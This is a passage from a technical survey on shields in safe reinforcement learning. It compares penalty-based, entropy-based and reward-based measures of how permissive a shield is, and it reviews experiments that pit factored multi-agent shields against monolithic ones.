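Weights let a measure reflect how much each action matters, but someone has to choose them. Dräger and colleagues advise choosing penalties according to the actions' relative importance, and note that the totals need not mean anything by themselves. This advice is hard to follow for a shield, because designers often install one before anyone knows which actions earn the most reward. An earlier training run could supply estimates, but they would depend on the task and the shield used in that run.

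Some preferences do not fit any choice of weights. Suppose an agent can enter a room by either of two equally good doors. The penalty should be tiny for blocking one door but large for blocking both. Because penalties are added together, a tiny penalty for each door means the penalty for blocking both is also tiny.

Penalties can also favor shields that keep agents away from places where the shields are restrictive. Bouyer and colleagues noted in 2009 that blocking an edge early may avoid a large penalty later. Suppose the two agents start at a junction, from which they can go to the room or to an open yard where the shield never blocks a safe action. Blocking the way to the room incurs a single penalty of 1, while leaving it open leads to a penalty of 1 per step from the next step onwards, or 9 in total, even with the best fixed priority. The composed shield with the lowest penalty therefore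 closes off the room. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the penalty for blocking the way there above 9.

How the penalties are added up also determines how much frequently visited states count. In the earlier map with 100 states, splitting the shield removes 9 of 11 safe joint actions at one doorway. If each blocked action has a weight of 1, the static penalty is 9, however often the agents go there. If they spend a fifth of their time at the doorway, the average penalty is 1.8 per step. Bouyer and colleagues' long-run average uses the worst run, so it would still be 9 if the shield lets the agents stay at the doorway.

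None of these five papers calculates the penalty of a composed shield, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so. The linear program of Dräger and colleagues could in principle be adapted to search for the best masks. It would need a 0-or-1 variable for each action of each agent, and constraints that allow a joint action exactly when every agent's part of it is allowed. For two agents whose actions have variables u₁ and u₂, and a joint action with variable y, the constraints are y ≤ u₁, y ≤ u₂ and y ≥ u₁ + u₂ − 1. Size would be the main obstacle. The largest model that Dräger and colleagues solved has 96,666 states, while the three-car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues has about 162 million.

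## Entropy of the behaviour a shield allows

Counts and penalties are based on the actions a shield blocks in each state. Entropy instead measures how fast the number of allowed action sequences grows with their length. It needs no weights, and it captures the later effects of blocking an action, because doing so removes every sequence that would have continued from it.

### The growth rate and its eigenvalue

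Let N(T) be the number of action sequences of length T that a shield allows from its starting state. The growth rate, in bits per step, is

h = lim (1/T) × log₂ N(T) as T goes to infinity

An agent that can always choose between two actions has 2ᵀ sequences, so h = 1. If the shield leaves it one action at every step, h = 0.

Suppose for now that the environment makes no choices, so the current state and the action determine the next state. A matrix A can then describe any shield with finitely many states. Its entry A(s, t) is the number of allowed actions that lead from state s to state t. Each allowed sequence follows one path through the states, so N(T) is the sum of the starting state's row in the T-th power of A.

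Marcus, Roth and Siegel (2001), in *An Introduction to Coding for Constrained Systems*, a textbook on data recording, prove that h = log₂ λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. Suppose first that the agent can get from every state to every other. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, then guarantees a vector x with only positive entries for which Ax = λx. Applying A to x a total of T times gives λᵀx. So if each allowed sequence counts with the entry of x for the state where it ends, the total is λᵀ × x(s), where s is the starting state. Every entry of x lies between the smallest, x_min, and the largest, x_max, and therefore

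λᵀ × x(s)/x_max ≤ N(T) ≤ λᵀ × x(s)/x_min

The two fractions do not depend on T. After taking logarithms and dividing by T, their contribution shrinks to zero and log₂ λ remains.

If the agent cannot always return to a state it has left, the states fall into regions within which it can get from any state to any other. The overall growth rate is then the highest growth rate among the regions it can reach.

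### Spacing out "go" actions

Suppose an agent chooses between "wait" and "go" at every step, and two "go" actions in a row are unsafe. A monolithic shield forbids only two "go" actions in a row. A composed shield requires two waits after each "go", perhaps because one of its parts detects a step late that the way is clear.

| Shield | State | "Wait" leads to | "Go" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | ready | ready | resting |
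| Monolithic | resting | ready | blocked |
| Composed | ready | ready | resting 1 |
| Composed | resting 1 | resting 2 | blocked |
| Composed | resting 2 | ready | blocked |

The monolithic shield's matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ² = λ + 1, and the larger one is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The composed shield's matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ³ = λ² + 1, and the largest is about 1.466. The growth rates are therefore 0.694 bits per step for the monolithic shield and 0.551 for the composed one.

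Direct counting gives the same equations. Under the monolithic shield, a long sequence starts with "wait" or "go, wait", and any allowed sequence can follow, so N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 2). Under the composed shield, it starts with "wait" or "go, wait, wait", so N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 3).

| Steps | Monolithic | Composed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 144 | 60 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 17,711 | 2,745 | 6.5 |
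| 100 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 17,700 |

The growth rates alone give a ratio of about 20,000 after 100 steps. The exact ratio is a little lower because N(T) also has a constant factor that differs between the two shields. The mean number of allowed actions per state falls only from 1.5 to 1.33.

### Joint actions and larger systems

The same calculation works for joint actions. When ten agents are outside the room with space for one, they face the same choice at every step, so the matrix has a single entry, the number of allowed joint actions. The monolithic shield allows 11, which gives 3.46 bits per step. A priority shield allows 2 (1 bit), and unilateral masks allow 1 (0 bits). Over ten steps, the monolithic shield allows about 25 million times as many sequences as the priority shield.

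Marcus and colleagues show that the growth rates of independent systems add up. Two such rooms, each with its own ten agents, have a growth rate of 6.92 bits under the monolithic shield and 2 bits under priority shields. The priority shields keep 29 percent of the bits for one room and for two, whereas the share of allowed policies shrinks with every added room, so the growth rate is better suited to comparing systems of different sizes.

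It is also consistent with inclusion, because a shield that allows everything another allows never has a lower growth rate. If the agent can reach every state from every other under M, then removing even one allowed action lowers the rate.

For liveness properties, differences in permissiveness that would otherwise be unbounded become finite when measured by growth rate. Suppose a robot must keep going through a door, and a shield allows at most k waits between passages. The textbook's table gives a growth rate of 0.694 bits for k = 1, 0.947 for k = 3 and 0.9996 for k = 10. With no limit on waits the rate would be 1 bit, so raising k from 10 to 100 adds almost nothing.

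### Entropy games

When the environment also makes choices, counting every possible play would treat the environment's moves as the agent's freedom. Suppose that in each round, traffic sends a vehicle either to an open square, where its shield allows four actions, or to a narrow lane, where it allows one. There are 4 + 1 = 5 possible plays per round, or 2.32 bits. If the shield allowed only one action in the square, there would still be two plays, or 1 bit, although the vehicle would have no choice.

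One solution is to assume that the environment leaves the agent as little freedom as possible. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues (2015) studied games of this kind in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games*. Two players, Despot and Tribune, take turns choosing actions. An action can have several possible successor states, and a third party, the People, can pick among them in any way. Once Despot and Tribune have fixed their strategies, the People's choices determine the play, and the payoff is the factor by which the number of possible plays grows per round. Despot tries to minimise this factor and Tribune tries to maximise it.

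In the main example of Asarin and colleagues, Despot has a real choice in only one state. One action leaves the People a single successor, and the other leaves them two. Despot should choose the one that leaves two, because each of those successors has only one continuation after Tribune's move, while the single successor has three. The growth factor is then (3 + √17)/2, or about 3.56 per round, compared with at least 3.73 for the other action. Counting only the People's options in that state would have favoured the wrong action.

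Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and deciding whether the game's value is below a given number is in NP ∩ coNP. *The operator approach to entropy games* (2019) proves that this problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of Despot's states is fixed.

A shield fits the game well, though Asarin and colleagues do not discuss shields. The environment is Despot, the agents are the People, and the designer is Tribune, who picks a safe set of joint actions in each state. If the designer may pick any safe set, M is optimal. If the set has to be Cartesian and every agent sees the full state, the result on optimal strategies means that one fixed set of masks per state achieves the highest growth rate, so letting agents take turns having priority does not increase it.

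However, the worst-case growth rate can miss losses. In the traffic example, Despot always sends the vehicle into the lane, so the rate is 0 bits. It would still be 0 if a composed shield cut the four actions in the square to one.

### The entropy of a randomised policy

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. A policy's entropy therefore depends on the agent as well as the shield. Under the monolithic shield for "wait" and "go", an agent that always alternates between them has entropy 0. An agent that picks evenly among the allowed actions averages 0.667 bits per step, because it has a choice in two thirds of its steps.

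The highest entropy any policy can reach under this shield is 0.694 bits per step, which equals the growth rate. The agent reaches it by waiting with probability 0.618 and going with probability 0.382 whenever it has a choice. Marcus and colleagues prove that a policy with entropy equal to the growth rate exists for every shield under which the agent can get from any state to any other. The growth rate can therefore be read as the maximum unpredictability that a shield permits.

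Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, compute policies with the highest entropy among those that fulfil a task, for example to keep an observer from predicting a robot's route. They add up entropy over the whole run, so the total can be infinite for a system that never stops. Even for a task that ends, the total may have no maximum. If the robot at the door goes through with probability p at each step, the total is 2 bits for p = 0.5, 4.7 bits for p = 0.1 and 8.1 bits for p = 0.01. It keeps rising as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the robot never goes through.

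Savas and colleagues also define entropy over the sequence of states, so randomness in the environment adds to it. That makes sense if the aim is to confuse an observer, but it would make the same shield look more permissive on a slippery floor than on a dry one.

### Control improvisation

Control improvisation makes randomness part of the specification. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, require a controller to meet three conditions against every possible adversary over a fixed number of steps:

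- **Hard constraint:** every play satisfies it.
- **Soft constraint:** a play satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **Randomness:** no single play has a probability above ρ.

The last condition requires at least 1/ρ plays to remain available whatever the adversary does. Fremont and Seshia call the number of such plays the width, and they compute it backwards from the end. On the agent's turn they add the widths of all possible next positions, and on the adversary's turn they take the smallest. A suitable controller exists exactly when the width is at least 1/ρ for the hard constraint and at least (1 − ε)/ρ for both constraints together.

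In the paper's small example, an agent and an adversary take turns adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 or leaving it alone. The counter starts at 0 and must stay between −2 and 2 for four moves. If the agent first leaves the counter alone, the adversary can limit the agent's next turn to two options. If the agent first adds or subtracts 1, the adversary can limit that turn to one option. Summing over the three first moves gives a width of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, compared with the agent's nine possible pairs of moves. In a larger test, a patrolling drone had to visit four places without hitting another drone. The smallest achievable ρ was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so at least 450 billion plays remained available in the worst case.

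For a shield, (1/T) × log₂ of the width would be a finite-horizon version of the payoff in an entropy game. Fremont and Seshia consider only finite plays because they do not see how best to extend their randomness condition to infinite ones.

*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) replaces the limit on single plays with a minimum causal entropy. This is the expected sum of the entropies of the agent's choices, each conditioned only on what has happened so far. The environment's random moves add no entropy themselves and affect only which later choices enter the average. The method assumes the worst case for moves whose probabilities are unknown.

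Their equations also give the highest causal entropy that a shield permits, if one leaves out the term for performance. Let V₀(s) = 0 in every state. With k steps left,

Vₖ(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(Σ P(t | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(t))

where the outer sum covers the actions a that the shield allows in s, and the inner sum covers their possible successors t. If every action has only one outcome, this is exactly log₂ of the number of allowed sequences.

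The treatments of the environment give very different results in the traffic example. Suppose the square and the lane are equally likely and each of the four actions in the square leads to a different state:

| Measure | Calculation | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Number of all plays | log₂ 5 | 2.32 |
| Entropy of the states, with even choices | 1 + 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| Causal entropy | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 | 1 |
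| Worst case | log₂ 1 | 0 |

Causal entropy suits this case best because it excludes the traffic's randomness and would fall to 0 if a composed shield removed the choices in the square. However, it requires the probabilities of the environment's moves.

### Worthless and valuable behaviour

The growth rate can show a serious loss that barely changes a count of allowed actions per state. Suppose an agent can move through a one-way gate from a region with a growth rate of 1 bit to a region with a rate of 2 bits. Blocking the gate removes only one action in one state, but it halves the overall rate from 2 bits to 1. If the agent starts in the 2-bit region instead and the gate leads to the 1-bit region, blocking the gate doesn't change the rate, even if the agent's goal is behind it.

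The more general weakness is that every sequence counts the same, whether or not it is useful. Suppose each agent outside the room has a lamp, which it can turn on or off whenever it waits. This adds nothing of value, but it changes the results considerably:

| Shield | Bits without lamps | Bits with lamps | Share of monolithic bits with lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 3.46 | 12.58 | 100% |
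| One agent has priority | 1 | 10.58 | 84% |
| Unilateral masks | 0 | 10 | 79% |

When lamps are included, a shield that never lets anyone into the room appears to keep 79 percent of the freedom. Before counting, designers can merge actions that make no difference to the task to avoid this problem, but they then have to decide which actions those are.

Asarin and colleagues also describe a weighted version of entropy games, which can give some actions more importance. Each transition has a whole-number weight, and each play is counted as many times as the product of its transitions' weights. If agent 1's entry has weight 3 and all other joint actions have weight 1, giving priority to agent 1 yields log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while giving priority to agent 2 yields 1 bit. But someone has to choose the weights, as with penalties.

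Even with good weights, the growth rate predicts the return no better than a count of actions does, because a shield that allows only the best joint action in each state has a growth rate of 0.

### Use on shields

A shield's permissiveness can be measured by the growth rate or causal entropy of the behaviour it allows, but no published work appears to have done this. Recent work on shields, including that of Heck and colleagues and *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), still defines permissiveness through sets of allowed policies or actions. *Synthesis of Infinite-State Systems with Random Behavior* (2020) notes that generating random behaviour is related to permissive games, but gives no guarantee about how random its controllers are.

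Trying the entropy measure would take little computing once a shield exists, because each step of the backward calculation needs one pass through the allowed actions. The grid-map shields of Melcer and colleagues would be small enough for a first test.

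## How blocked actions affect exploration, learning speed and reward

Counts, penalties and growth rates don't measure how much reward an agent gets under a shield. Blocking actions can lower the best return a learning agent can achieve, and can keep it from reaching the states it would have to visit to notice the loss. But having fewer actions to choose from can also speed up learning, so an agent under a restrictive shield may do better than one under a more permissive shield early in training and worse by the end.

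### The best return that remains

Let M be the maximally permissive shield and C a safe composed shield for the same model. To keep the argument short, suppose that both depend only on the current state, and that one learner sees the full state and picks the joint action. Let V_M(s) be the highest expected return from state s under M. The value of taking action a in s, and then acting as well as M permits, is

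Q_M(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(t | s, a) × V_M(t)

where the sum covers all successors t. The gap of a state compares the best action M allows there with the best one C allows:

gap(s) = (highest Q_M(s, a) for a in M(s)) − (highest Q_M(s, a) for a in C(s))

Now take the policy π that always picks the action in C(s) with the highest Q_M. Compared with the best play under M, it loses gap(s) at the current step. It then arrives in some state t, where the same comparison applies again, discounted by γ:

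V_M(s) − V_π(s) = gap(s) + γ × Σ P(t | s, π(s)) × (V_M(t) − V_π(t))

Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly turns the loss into a sum along the run:

V_M(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = expected value of gap(s₀) + γ × gap(s₁) + γ² × gap(s₂) + …

If δ is the largest gap in any state the agent can reach under C, this sum is at most δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). The best policy under C does at least as well as π, so

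V_M(s₀) − V_C(s₀) ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

The number of blocked actions does not appear in this bound. Suppose ten agents stand outside the room with space for one, and γ = 0.9. A step earns 1 if agent 1 enters, 0.2 if any other agent enters, and 0 if everyone waits.

| Shield | Safe joint actions kept | Gap | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 11 of 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 has priority | 2 of 11 | 0 | 10 |
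| Agent 2 has priority | 2 of 11 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Blocks only agent 1's entry | 10 of 11 | 0.8 | 2 |

Blocking the one good joint action reduces the return by 80 percent, while blocking nine poor ones does not reduce it at all. Blocking the good action loses 0.8 at every step here, so the total discounted loss of 8 equals the bound, 0.8/(1 − 0.9).

The loss is much smaller if agents rarely encounter the gap. Suppose the only gap is 5, at a doorway that the agents reach once, 20 steps after the start. The bound is 50, but summing along the run gives a loss of at most 0.9²⁰ × 5, or about 0.6.

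The gap uses long-term values because an action may matter only for the rewards it leads to later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step that earns nothing immediately but leads to a reward of 10 three steps later is worth 7.29. If the best alternative is worth 5, blocking that step creates a gap of 2.29. Computing the gaps therefore requires the long-term values V_M, which designers rarely have when they build a shield.

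A learner restricted by M can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a "perfect" safety filter, which blocks the same actions as M. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment, and the filtered environment is still an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The filter leaves every safe policy available and makes any other policy safe by correcting its unsafe actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards, episodes that start in the safe set, and transition probabilities and rewards that stay the same over time.

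The convergence argument also holds for a composed shield, but the learner then approaches V_C instead of V_M. Alshiekh and colleagues add two conditions. If the shield has memory, the learner must observe the shield's internal state, or the same action will seem to have different effects at different times. If the shield replaces blocked actions at random, the replacement probabilities must not change during training.

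### What the learner cannot discover

An agent never visits a state that it can reach only through blocked actions. In the Pressure Plate task of Adalat and colleagues, the stricter rule for ordinary shields keeps the runner out of the doors, so the runner collects no data about the goal behind them. Its learning curve can still level off as if it had found the best policy, so a flat curve under a composed shield does not show that splitting the shield left the achievable reward unchanged. If an engineer later installs a more permissive shield, the agent has no experience with the newly allowed actions and has to explore again.

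The problem is worse when the shield depends on what the agent has explored. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where designers know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. The method estimates the probabilities during training and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the estimated probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps is at least 95 percent, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible after taking it. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

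The estimates are intervals, and by default the shield uses the worst value in each interval. An action that the agent has hardly tried has a wide interval, so the shield may block it even if it is safe. The agent then gathers no data about the action, so the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it.

To keep the agent exploring, Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield in 5 percent of its steps and choose at random among all actions. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, agents eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. In two of the five test tasks, this kept them from finding better routes. Ignoring the shield makes training less safe, so the method suits simulators and systems that can survive an occasional failure.

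A more cautious shield did not always make the final policy safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the worst-case shield kept the agent on an imperfect early route that looked safe because the agent had flown it often. A less explored route might have been safer.

Their "gravity" task gives an idea of how much this can cost. The agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

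| Shield | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Computed from estimates | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The two shields lead to nearly the same risk, but the one computed from estimates yields less than half the reward. This resembles the loss from splitting a shield, where the extra restriction also adds little or no safety. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the shield based on estimates also changed during training. After its first update, the agents' reward dropped in several tasks and recovered only as they adapted. Updating the shield every 2,000 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the final reward in the gravity task to 12.92, but also doubled the share of unsafe episodes to 8.2 percent.

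### Why fewer actions can speed up learning

Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it finds one particular sequence of ten actions. With five actions available at each step, a random attempt has a 1 in 5¹⁰ chance of succeeding, or about 1 in 9.8 million. If a shield blocks two actions at each step but leaves the rewarded sequence open, the chance rises to 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. If the shield blocks any step of that sequence, the agent can never earn the reward.

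Avoiding failure also helps, because a failure usually ends the episode. If an unshielded agent fails with probability 0.2 at each step, it survives 20 steps in only 1.2 percent of episodes and rarely reaches a reward more than 20 steps away. A shielded agent always survives that long, although it may still go in the wrong direction.

Several experiments fit this account. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal on a grid while an adversary patrolled it. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for getting caught and 0.01 for every step. Shielded agents soon learned the task, while unshielded agents kept getting caught and never learned to avoid the adversary. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight. They found that unfiltered agents didn't converge if episodes ended at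 the first violation, so they let those episodes continue.

The benefit of filtering actions depends on how often an agent would otherwise run into danger. Oh and colleagues tested this on two simulated car tasks, using five random seeds for each method. In the first, the car earns more by driving faster around a circle inside a square wall, so pursuing reward leads to crashes. Agents trained with the strictest working filter learned much faster than unfiltered ones and ended with a higher return. In the second, the car drives to a fixed goal, and the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. The filter made little difference to learning speed in this task.

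Alshiekh and colleagues had already seen a similar range of results in their first experiments with shields. In the water tank experiment, agents learned an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the video game Seaquest, the shield only determined when the submarine had to surface or stay down, and the score was about the same with and without the shield.

Learning in fewer steps does not always save computing time. With the filter on and episodes starting in safe states, the drone agents of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than ordinary agents, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long, because the filter solved an optimisation problem at every step, so reaching 200 took roughly twice the computing time. In a more detailed simulator, which was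 itself slow, the filter added only about 13 percent to the time per step.

All these experiments compare a shield with no shield, so much of what the agent loses is unsafe. Splitting a shield removes further actions that are safe. The nearest test of that comes from Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, whose shields also block safe actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. They tried them on three tasks:

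| Task | What the shield blocks | Result with the shield | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pushes that worsen a lean of more than 3 degrees | Converged in 200 episodes | Not converged after 500 |
| Keeping a car in its lane | Steering outwards when more than halfway to the edge | Converged in 40 episodes | Struggled to find a solution |
| Flying a bird through gaps between pipes | Moving further away from the height of the gap | Converged in 1,550 episodes | Converged in 1,750 episodes |

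These shields encode part of the solution to the task. A designer who knows that steering towards the edge is always a mistake can block that action and keep the gap at zero. A split shield blocks any safe action that its parts cannot verify, regardless of how much reward it would earn, so these results do not show that a split shield would speed up learning in the same way.

### Varying the strictness of one shield

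A more direct test keeps the task fixed and makes the shield stricter in steps. Brorholt and colleagues did this by changing how many steps ahead the shield checks for danger. A longer lookahead includes more possible accidents, so fewer actions reach the required 95 percent. Each entry gives the reward of the final policy, followed by the share of unsafe episodes:

| Task | 6 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
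|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antlion | 6.42 (3.1%) | 5.71 (4.2%) | 4.67 (4.9%) | 4.39 (4.4%) | 5.27 (4.4%) | 5.33 (3.1%) |
| Sinkholes | 48.50 (3.3%) | 56.31 (3.7%) | 57.12 (3.4%) | 56.35 (3.7%) | 57.05 (3.7%) | 57.18 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| Gravity | 24.61 (47.1%) | 22.16 (21.5%) | 19.36 (13.2%) | 13.55 (6.9%) | 8.27 (4.0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

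Only the gravity task shows a steady decline in reward as the shield's lookahead increases. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses at the first step between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. Nothing changes up to a lookahead of 75. At 100, the agent switches to the safe road, which cuts its reward by almost half.

In the sinkholes task, where the agent must avoid holes on the way to several goals, the reward rises with the lookahead at first and then stays about the same. In the antlion task, where an ant has to get around a predator, the reward falls and then partly recovers as the lookahead increases. Episodes in the fifth task, with the aircraft, last only 20 steps, so the results stop changing once the lookahead reaches 25.

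The table therefore gives no general rate at which reward falls as a shield becomes stricter. It also mixes two causes, because a longer lookahead changes both the safety requirement and the permissiveness. Much of the reward lost in the gravity task results from reducing accidents, whereas a composed shield has to meet the same safety requirement as M. A longer lookahead also isn't stricter in every state. If no action reaches 95 percent any more, the shield switches to its fallback rule, which may allow a different set of actions.

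Pranger and Könighofer varied the risk threshold instead. Their agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, where it has a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south. A lower threshold forces it to keep farther from the lava. In averages over five runs, agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both reached a high reward early in training. Making the shield ten times stricter had little visible downside here, presumably because the safer route to the goal was nearly as good.

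### What the learner hears about a blocked action

Two experiments with the same shield can give different results if their designers handle blocked actions differently. Besides masking and replacement, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the blocked one, such as the sharpest turn that is still safe.

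These methods lead to different exploration. Suppose one learner picks the joint action for the ten agents outside the room, at first uniformly at random, and M allows 11 of the 1,024 joint actions. With masking, the learner tries agent 1's entry once in 11 steps on average. If the shield replaces every blocked joint action with "everyone waits", that drops to once in 1,024 steps. Replacing blocked joint actions with a random safe one restores the rate to once in 11. With projection, agents spend much of their time at the edge of what is allowed, because the shield moves every unsafe proposal there.

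When a shield replaces an action, the learner can store either the action it proposed or the one the system executed. As Krasowski and colleagues explain, storing the executed action attributes the outcome to the action that caused it, but some algorithms are meant to learn only from actions chosen by their current policy. Storing the proposed action suits those algorithms, but the agent then learns that a blocked action has the same effects as its replacement.

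Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with the same shield in a grid world with a moving opponent. Some agents proposed one action per step, and others ranked three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only agents that proposed three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. The others settled on worse paths, although the shield allowed the best one. An agent that proposes three actions can also learn from up to four actions per step, so it has more data as well as better replacements for blocked actions.

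In principle, a penalty for blocked actions does not change which allowed policy is best, because that policy never incurs it. But an agent that still explores does incur it, and some algorithms include the penalty in their estimates of a state's value. Suppose the agent picks a random action in 5 percent of its steps, and the penalty is 10 per blocked action. In a state where M blocks one of five actions, the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1 per step. If a composed shield blocks four of the five, the average is 0.4. The agent may then learn to avoid this state even if the one remaining action is the best, which can make the loss from splitting look larger than it is.

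Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied such a penalty for the simulated drone. It was proportional to the square of the filter's correction. They then tested the trained agents with and without the filter, excluding penalties from the return, which could be at most 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
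| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Returns with the filter vary by about 14 points between seeds and starting positions, so the differences in return between the smaller penalties mean little. The drop at a penalty weight of 100 is larger and suggests that a heavy penalty makes agents too cautious. Agents trained with a small penalty relied on the filter to correct them and failed almost completely without it.

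Politowicz and colleagues describe the same dependence when they call a shield a "crutch". Their version of the original shielding method gave each blocked action the reward earned by the action that replaced it, and it did worse than their own shields in all three tasks. But its safety rule for the pole ignored the cart's position, even though that can also end an episode, so the comparison changed both the feedback and the shield.

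Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor with five learning algorithms. Replacement did best on average, and penalizing the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved training. Masking may have done worse partly because it was less permissive. The masks for continuous actions could express only a box centred in the action space, so if the safe actions lay mostly to one side, the mask had to exclude many of them.

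### When restriction harms and when it helps

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter does not hinder learning or lower the final return if it blocks nothing unnecessarily. Many researchers expect hard safety constraints to do both. Oh and colleagues cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for this view and call it a misconception. Their theorem does not cover composed shields that block good actions, and they warn that too small a safe set may keep the agent from high rewards.

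Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' best unfiltered drone agents earned a reward of 229.0, compared with 214.1 for the best filtered ones. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the figure eight the drone was supposed to fly, so no safe policy could follow the whole path. That loss comes from the safety requirement itself, so M would have it too.

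Adding a shield may also cause harm if the agent learned without one. Such an agent may keep steering towards a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back, which engineers call chattering. In the drone experiments, agents trained without a filter or penalty changed their motor commands more than twice as fast under the filter as agents trained with a filter and a penalty weight of 1. This harm largely disappears if the agent trains with the shield from the start.

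Blocking actions is most likely to help if failures are frequent, rewards are far away and the blocked actions are poor. It harms the final return if it removes an action that the best policy needs in a state the agent often visits. It can also harm learning by leaving the agent too few actions to compare. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn properly if a mask leaves it only one or a few actions. This may not be a problem if the remaining actions are the right ones.

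The same shield can both speed up learning and lower the reward an agent eventually earns, and the length of the experiment decides which effect appears. Suppose there are two goals, worth 10 and 8, and each requires its own sequence of ten actions. M allows four actions per step and leaves both goals reachable. A composed shield allows three and blocks the way to the goal worth 10. After 100,000 random attempts, an agent under the composed shield has an 82 percent chance of having found the goal worth 8, while an agent under M has a 17 percent chance of having found either goal. After ten million attempts, both agents have almost certainly found the best goal open to them, so the agent under M earns 10 and the agent under the composed shield earns 8.

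## Experiments comparing factored and monolithic shields

To measure what is lost when a shield is split, an experimenter has to train the same learner on the same task, once under a monolithic shield and once under a composed one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did this in 2021, Melcer and colleagues in 2022 and Carr and colleagues in 2025. Three other studies, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, are similar but leave out the monolithic shield or change the learner as well. The experiments from before 2025 mostly use simple learners, but they provide the only printed returns for teams of agents under both kinds of shield.

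### Two agents on four small maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used four grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two agents walk from their starting squares to their targets. An agent receives −1 for a valid move, −10 for hitting a wall, −30 for hitting the other agent and 100 for arriving. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent ignores the other except in situations where the two have come into conflict. They trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran 10 test episodes, still exploring 5 percent of the time. The results are averages over 10 independent runs, and no agents collided under either shield:

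| Map | Shortest route | Steps, monolithic | Steps, factored | Reward, monolithic | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| SUNY | 10 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 |
| MIT | 18 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 |

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned under the two shields as having "similar quality". That is fair for ISR, where the reward is almost the same. On Pentagon and SUNY, the reward is 4 and 5 percent lower under the factored shield. The description is hard to justify for MIT, where the reward is 49 percent lower.

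The MIT reward under the factored shield is puzzlingly low given its step count. An agent that makes only valid moves and arrives on step n should collect about 101 − n points. This formula comes within 1.5 points of all four rewards under the monolithic shield. Under the factored shield, it predicts 93.7 for ISR, 87.8 for Pentagon and 87.0 for SUNY, each within about 3 points of the actual reward. For MIT it predicts 71.0, 33 points too high.

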